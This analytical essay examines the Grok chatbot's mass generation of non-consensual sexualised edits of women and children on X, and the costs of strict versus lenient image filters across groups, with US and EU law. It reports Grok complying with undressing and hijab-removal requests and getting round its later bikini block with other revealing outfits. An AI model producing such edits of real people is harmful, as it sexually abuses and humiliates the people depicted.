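Most complaints about nudity filters are that they are too strict with women. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social platform X, was not strict enough. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began replying to photographs of women and children on X with requests for Grok to undress them, and its public account posted the results. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

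| Estimate by | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women (1.8 million) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised images of women, men or children (over 3 million) |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of them women |

The third row comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), and multiplying its two percentages gives 43%, close to the newspaper's figure. The newspaper used one model to identify women and another, apparently OpenAI's moderation service, to judge whether the picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. A classifier that over-flags women would inflate that estimate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted any picture of a person in swimwear as sexualised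 and, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, did not assess whether people had consented. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is scaled up from 101 images in its sample, so the true number could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000. These uncertainties don't change the overall picture of mass abuse.

Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026) reports that one target, Samantha Smith, told the BBC that the altered picture "looked like me and it felt like me". When she posted about it, other users asked Grok to make more.

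Some users targeted religious dress. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* (2026) describes an account with over 180,000 followers that asked Grok to remove three women's hijabs and dress them in revealing outfits. Grok did so, and the result got more than 700,000 views. WIRED's reporter Tenbarge found that about 5% of 500 Grok images from 6 to 9 January showed a woman with religious or cultural clothing, such as a hijab, a sari or a nun's habit, removed or added at a user's request. That is only about 25 images, too few to compare how often users targeted each group. Such edits are often not sexually explicit, which WIRED says makes consequences for their creators and for X less likely.

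On 8 January, X restricted Grok's image tool on the platform to paying users. A week later, the company said it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its separate app and website still made sexual content in private. The new rule concerned revealing clothes, so it didn't address headscarves. In the Guardian's tests, Grok refused to remove a dress but removed a hijab.

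Governments responded more slowly. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January, and the European Commission began one too. DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026) reports a British plan to extend the law to chatbots that talk to only one user. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images, and in October it published an update on its Grok investigation. The Commission's case was still open on 3 December, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

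The EU's ban on systems that make such pictures took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against these images (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). On 3 December, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still reachable (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online*, 2026).

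### Loosening or tightening the filter

People who want stricter filters can argue that missed harms also affect women, and more severely. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. That count includes search results for pages that may never have held a picture. A narrower, firmer count includes only the eight members, all women, who had manipulated sexual images online at the time. A woman can appeal if a filter removes her holiday photograph, but she can't undo strangers having seen a fake nude of her.

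The argument for looser filters is that strict ones punish women for the abuse they suffer. Every day, strict filters remove pictures of women in swimwear, of breast examinations and of surgery scars, most of which harm nobody. The number of wrongful flags also grows with the number of harmless pictures checked, so even a low rate of wrongful flags becomes a large burden.

Both arguments are right about the harm, and they conflict only because both rest on the assumption that one score has to handle both problems. A nudity classifier cannot detect consent. A woman's own bikini photograph and a fake in which Grok added a bikini to a picture of her can get the same score, and when they do, no threshold can allow her photograph and block the fake.

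The company that runs the image editor has more information than a platform that receives only the finished picture. It receives the original photograph and the request, so it can refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded picture without judging how much skin is acceptable in general. A wrongful refusal also does less harm to the user than a wrongful removal by a platform, because the user loses one edited picture and still has the original. It therefore makes sense to be strict about edits of real people and more lenient about photographs that people post, although swimwear shops and artists would lose some legitimate edits.

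### Who sets the costs

Hao and colleagues at Google Research call the choice of what to filter a "normative governance decision". In practice companies make it, usually without stating a price. Some prices are visible in their results anyway. When OpenAI let the chat model refuse image requests as well, its GPT-4o image generator produced unsafe output in 1.6 percentage points fewer cases and refused 8.5 points more of the acceptable requests. If harmful and acceptable requests were equally common, that would be worthwhile only if one missed harm cost more than about five wrongful refusals. If one request in a hundred were harmful, it would have to cost more than about 530. (Ordinary requests are probably easier to judge than the ones in the test, so the real price is lower.)

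xAI seems to have put the cost of a missed harm very low. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that the company removed its guardrails or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. X's three annual risk reports under the DSA don't mention Grok, and one rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The women in the pictures had no say, and many of them were not Grok users whom the company might lose.

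Regulators can change how companies weigh wrongful flags against missed harms. Companies that break the new EU ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). The ban sets no matching penalty for refusing a harmless request, so a cautious company has a reason to lower all its flagging thresholds. This would do the most harm to women whose ordinary pictures already score too high. Regulators could limit this side effect by asking companies for both error rates, broken down by group, as evidence that their safeguards are adequate.

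### Retraining on better data

No threshold can correct a filter that scores harmless material from one group too high, so the most attractive remedy is to fix the scores. Kim and colleagues tried this for dialect. They trained the same type of text classifier as NSFW-T several times on about 4,150 prompts, changing only the share written in the five dialects, and measured how far each dialect's false positive rate was from the rate in Standard American English (SAE).

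| Share of SAE in the training data | Dialect prompts (approximate) | Average gap in false positive rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 11.5 |
| 99.5% | 20 | 5.2 |
| 99% | 40 | 0.1 |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 3,460 | 0.0 |

About 40 dialect prompts, or eight per dialect, nearly removed the gap. At 99.5%, drawing dialect prompts more often during training narrowed the gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points. A more elaborate method, which concentrates on whichever group the classifier handles worst, did no better.

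These results are averages of ten training runs, and the runs with little or no dialect data varied widely. The SAE-only classifier was 95% accurate overall, but its accuracy on the worst group averaged 68%. A company that trained such a filter once and looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the problem.

The experiment supports the claim that missing data caused the gap, but the test is probably too easy to show that 40 examples would repair a real filter. The harmless prompts began as photo captions, which a language model expanded with phrases such as "35mm lens" and "8k". The harmful prompts came from a different collection and weren't expanded this way. A classifier could learn to recognise photography jargon instead of harmlessness and still pass the test, because the test prompts came from the same two sources. Accuracy reached almost 100%, far above what real filters achieve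 on ambiguous requests. Kim and colleagues attribute this accuracy to a real difference between harmful and harmless content.

The same language model also wrote the dialect in both the training and the test prompts. The classifier may have learned not to flag that model's imitation of African American English, but it could still flag the dialect as people write it. A stronger test would use harmless prompts that people wrote in dialect, along with harmful prompts in the photographer's style.

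Retraining has also reduced wrongful flags on images, with a small loss in detection. *BiasShield* (Chambel Vieira and Sengul, 2026) describes a browser extension that detects misogynistic pictures rather than nudity. The first version wrongly flagged 34.5% of harmless images of women and 1% of other harmless images of people. After further training on neutral photographs, it flagged none in either group, but the share of misogynistic memes it caught fell from 91.3% to 87.5%. If 2% of the images were misogynistic and half of the harmless ones showed women, the retraining would be worthwhile unless one missed meme did more harm than about 229 wrongful flags. Here too the test may be easy, because memes have text on them and the neutral photographs were portraits and fashion pictures.

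Retraining can change the generator as well as the filter, as OpenAI's reweighting of the training data for DALL·E 2 did. Retraining can't fix a policy that treats groups differently, because the classifier would learn that policy more accurately.

### Separate thresholds by group

A company that can't retrain its filter could set a higher threshold for pictures of women. In the hypothetical example, using the high threshold for pictures of women would cut their wrongful flags from 441 to 137, fewer than the men's 225, and lower the total cost by about 5%. It would also nearly double the number of harmful pictures of women that the filter misses, from 32 to 62. A threshold between medium and high would give women the same 225 wrongful flags as men and miss about 48 harmful pictures of women.

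If the missed pictures include undressed images of real women, eight wrongful flags may be too low a weight for each. At a weight of 20, the medium threshold would again give the lowest weighted total of errors for women. Retraining avoids this trade-off. If harmless pictures of women scored the same as those of men, the medium threshold would give 225 wrongful flags and 32 missed harms for both groups.

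The company would also need to identify the sex of the people in every picture to use different thresholds for men and women. Software that does this makes more mistakes with some groups than others, so pictures of many Black women, for example, could get the stricter threshold meant for men. Many pictures show both men and women, so it would be unclear which threshold applies. People who make abusive images could also learn which features trigger the more lenient threshold.

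### Human review, blurring and appeals

Having people review borderline pictures targets the filter's mistakes. In the example, 530 of the 20,000 pictures score between the medium and high thresholds. If reviewers judged 90% of them correctly and the filter decided all the other pictures, wrongful flags would fall to 167 for women and 76 for men, with 35 missed harms in each group. Review would be worthwhile if each one were less than about 0.7 times as burdensome as a wrongful flag.

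Scale is the main obstacle. OpenAI reports 3 billion images a week, and reviewing the same share of them would take about 80 million reviews a week. Strangers would also see people's private pictures. Repeated reviews can lead to more wrongful removals, as in the Oversight Board's case about a transgender and non-binary couple.

Blurring a picture or adding a warning makes each wrongful flag less harmful than removal would. If blurring a harmless picture does a fifth as much harm as removing it, and blurring a bad picture prevents half of its harm, the best threshold for calibrated scores falls from 11% to about 5%. The filter would then blur more pictures, and a skewed filter would mostly blur pictures of women. Blurring a breastfeeding photograph also marks it as indecent.

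Users can decide how to weigh wrongful flags against missed harms when the harm falls on the viewer. For *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) interviewed 12 people with phobias, trauma and similar sensitivities, then built a browser extension that blurs, redraws or rewrites whatever each user asks to avoid. In two user studies, participants felt safer and more in control. A company could use the same approach for harmless nudity and swimwear, letting each viewer choose a threshold. It would not protect a woman shown in a fake nude, because she is harmed when other people see it, and they can turn the blur off.

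Appeals correct mistakes after the damage, sometimes too late to matter, as when Instagram restored a Brazilian breast cancer post after the campaign had ended. They can also widen the gap between groups. If half of men and a fifth of women appealed against wrongful flags, and four in five appeals succeeded, the example's wrongful flags would fall from 225 to 135 for men and from 441 to 370 for women, raising the ratio from 2.0 to 2.7. People shown in abusive pictures need a separate way to get them removed. American and British rules now require platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours, but Shultz and colleagues note that the EU sets no fixed deadline and leaves victims to find and report the images.

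### Rewriting the policy

Some gaps come from the rules themselves, and the easiest way to fix those is to change the wording. A rule can treat women and men alike by allowing both to show a bare chest or by banning both, and the Oversight Board's advice to Meta pointed towards criteria that don't depend on sex. The EU's ban goes further, because it depends on whether the person gave explicit consent. But it covers only realistic images of a person's intimate parts or of sexual activity, so editing an image to remove someone's hijab without consent would normally fall outside it.

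A company could apply the consent rule to any edit that removes clothing from a real person, whatever the garment. This would give women in hijabs, saris and bikinis the same protection. The company would also have to retest its filter after changing the policy.

### Discrimination law in the United States

American law puts few limits on a filter that uses one threshold for everyone but burdens one group more. Plaintiffs can claim disparate impact only under particular statutes, mainly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for employment and the Fair Housing Act for housing. No federal statute clearly allows such claims over what a platform removes or an image generator refuses. The 1964 act's rules on public accommodations cover places such as hotels and restaurants, and they don't prohibit sex discrimination. Several courts have held that these rules don't apply to purely online services.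 Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most claims over their moderation, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about its main feed as protected speech.

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directs federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. Federal law hardly covered safety filters, so the order changed little for them directly, but it makes federal agencies unlikely to try to extend the law to them.

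Setting separate thresholds by group is legally riskier because it is disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment tests. That rule doesn't apply to filters, but it shows how American law treats group-specific cutoffs. A federal ban on intentional racial discrimination in contracts could apply to a paid image service that set its threshold by race. No court appears to have ruled on such a filter. Retraining with balanced data is less risky, since the retrained filter applies one rule to everyone.

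### Discrimination law in the EU

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers goods and services offered to the public. It prohibits neutral practices that put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practices have a legitimate aim and are appropriate and necessary. Protecting people from abuse is a legitimate aim, so a dispute over a filter would probably depend on whether a less skewed one could have protected them equally well. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice let a shopkeeper who was not Roma complain about a practice that targeted a mostly Roma district. A photographer might therefore be able to complain about the removal of pictures of people from another ethnic group.

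The directive on sex discrimination in goods and services has a similar test but excludes the content of media, so it may not cover removed photographs. Neither directive covers religion, so a woman for whom a service doesn't work because she wears a hijab would have to rely on national law or show a link to ethnic origin.

Separate thresholds would count as direct discrimination in most cases, though both directives leave room for national measures that compensate for a disadvantage. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the same court struck down an exemption that let insurers charge women and men different prices, even where statistics supported the difference. Data protection law is another obstacle, because a permanent threshold by ethnicity would need ethnicity data for every picture. The AI Act now permits companies to process such data, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

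The DSA doesn't prohibit skewed filters as such, but it requires platforms to apply their rules with due regard for users' fundamental rights, give reasons for removals, and handle complaints without relying only on automation. A woman can use the complaint process if a platform removes her own photograph or rejects her report of a fake one. The process covers posts on a platform, so a user whose image generator refuses a request can't rely on it.
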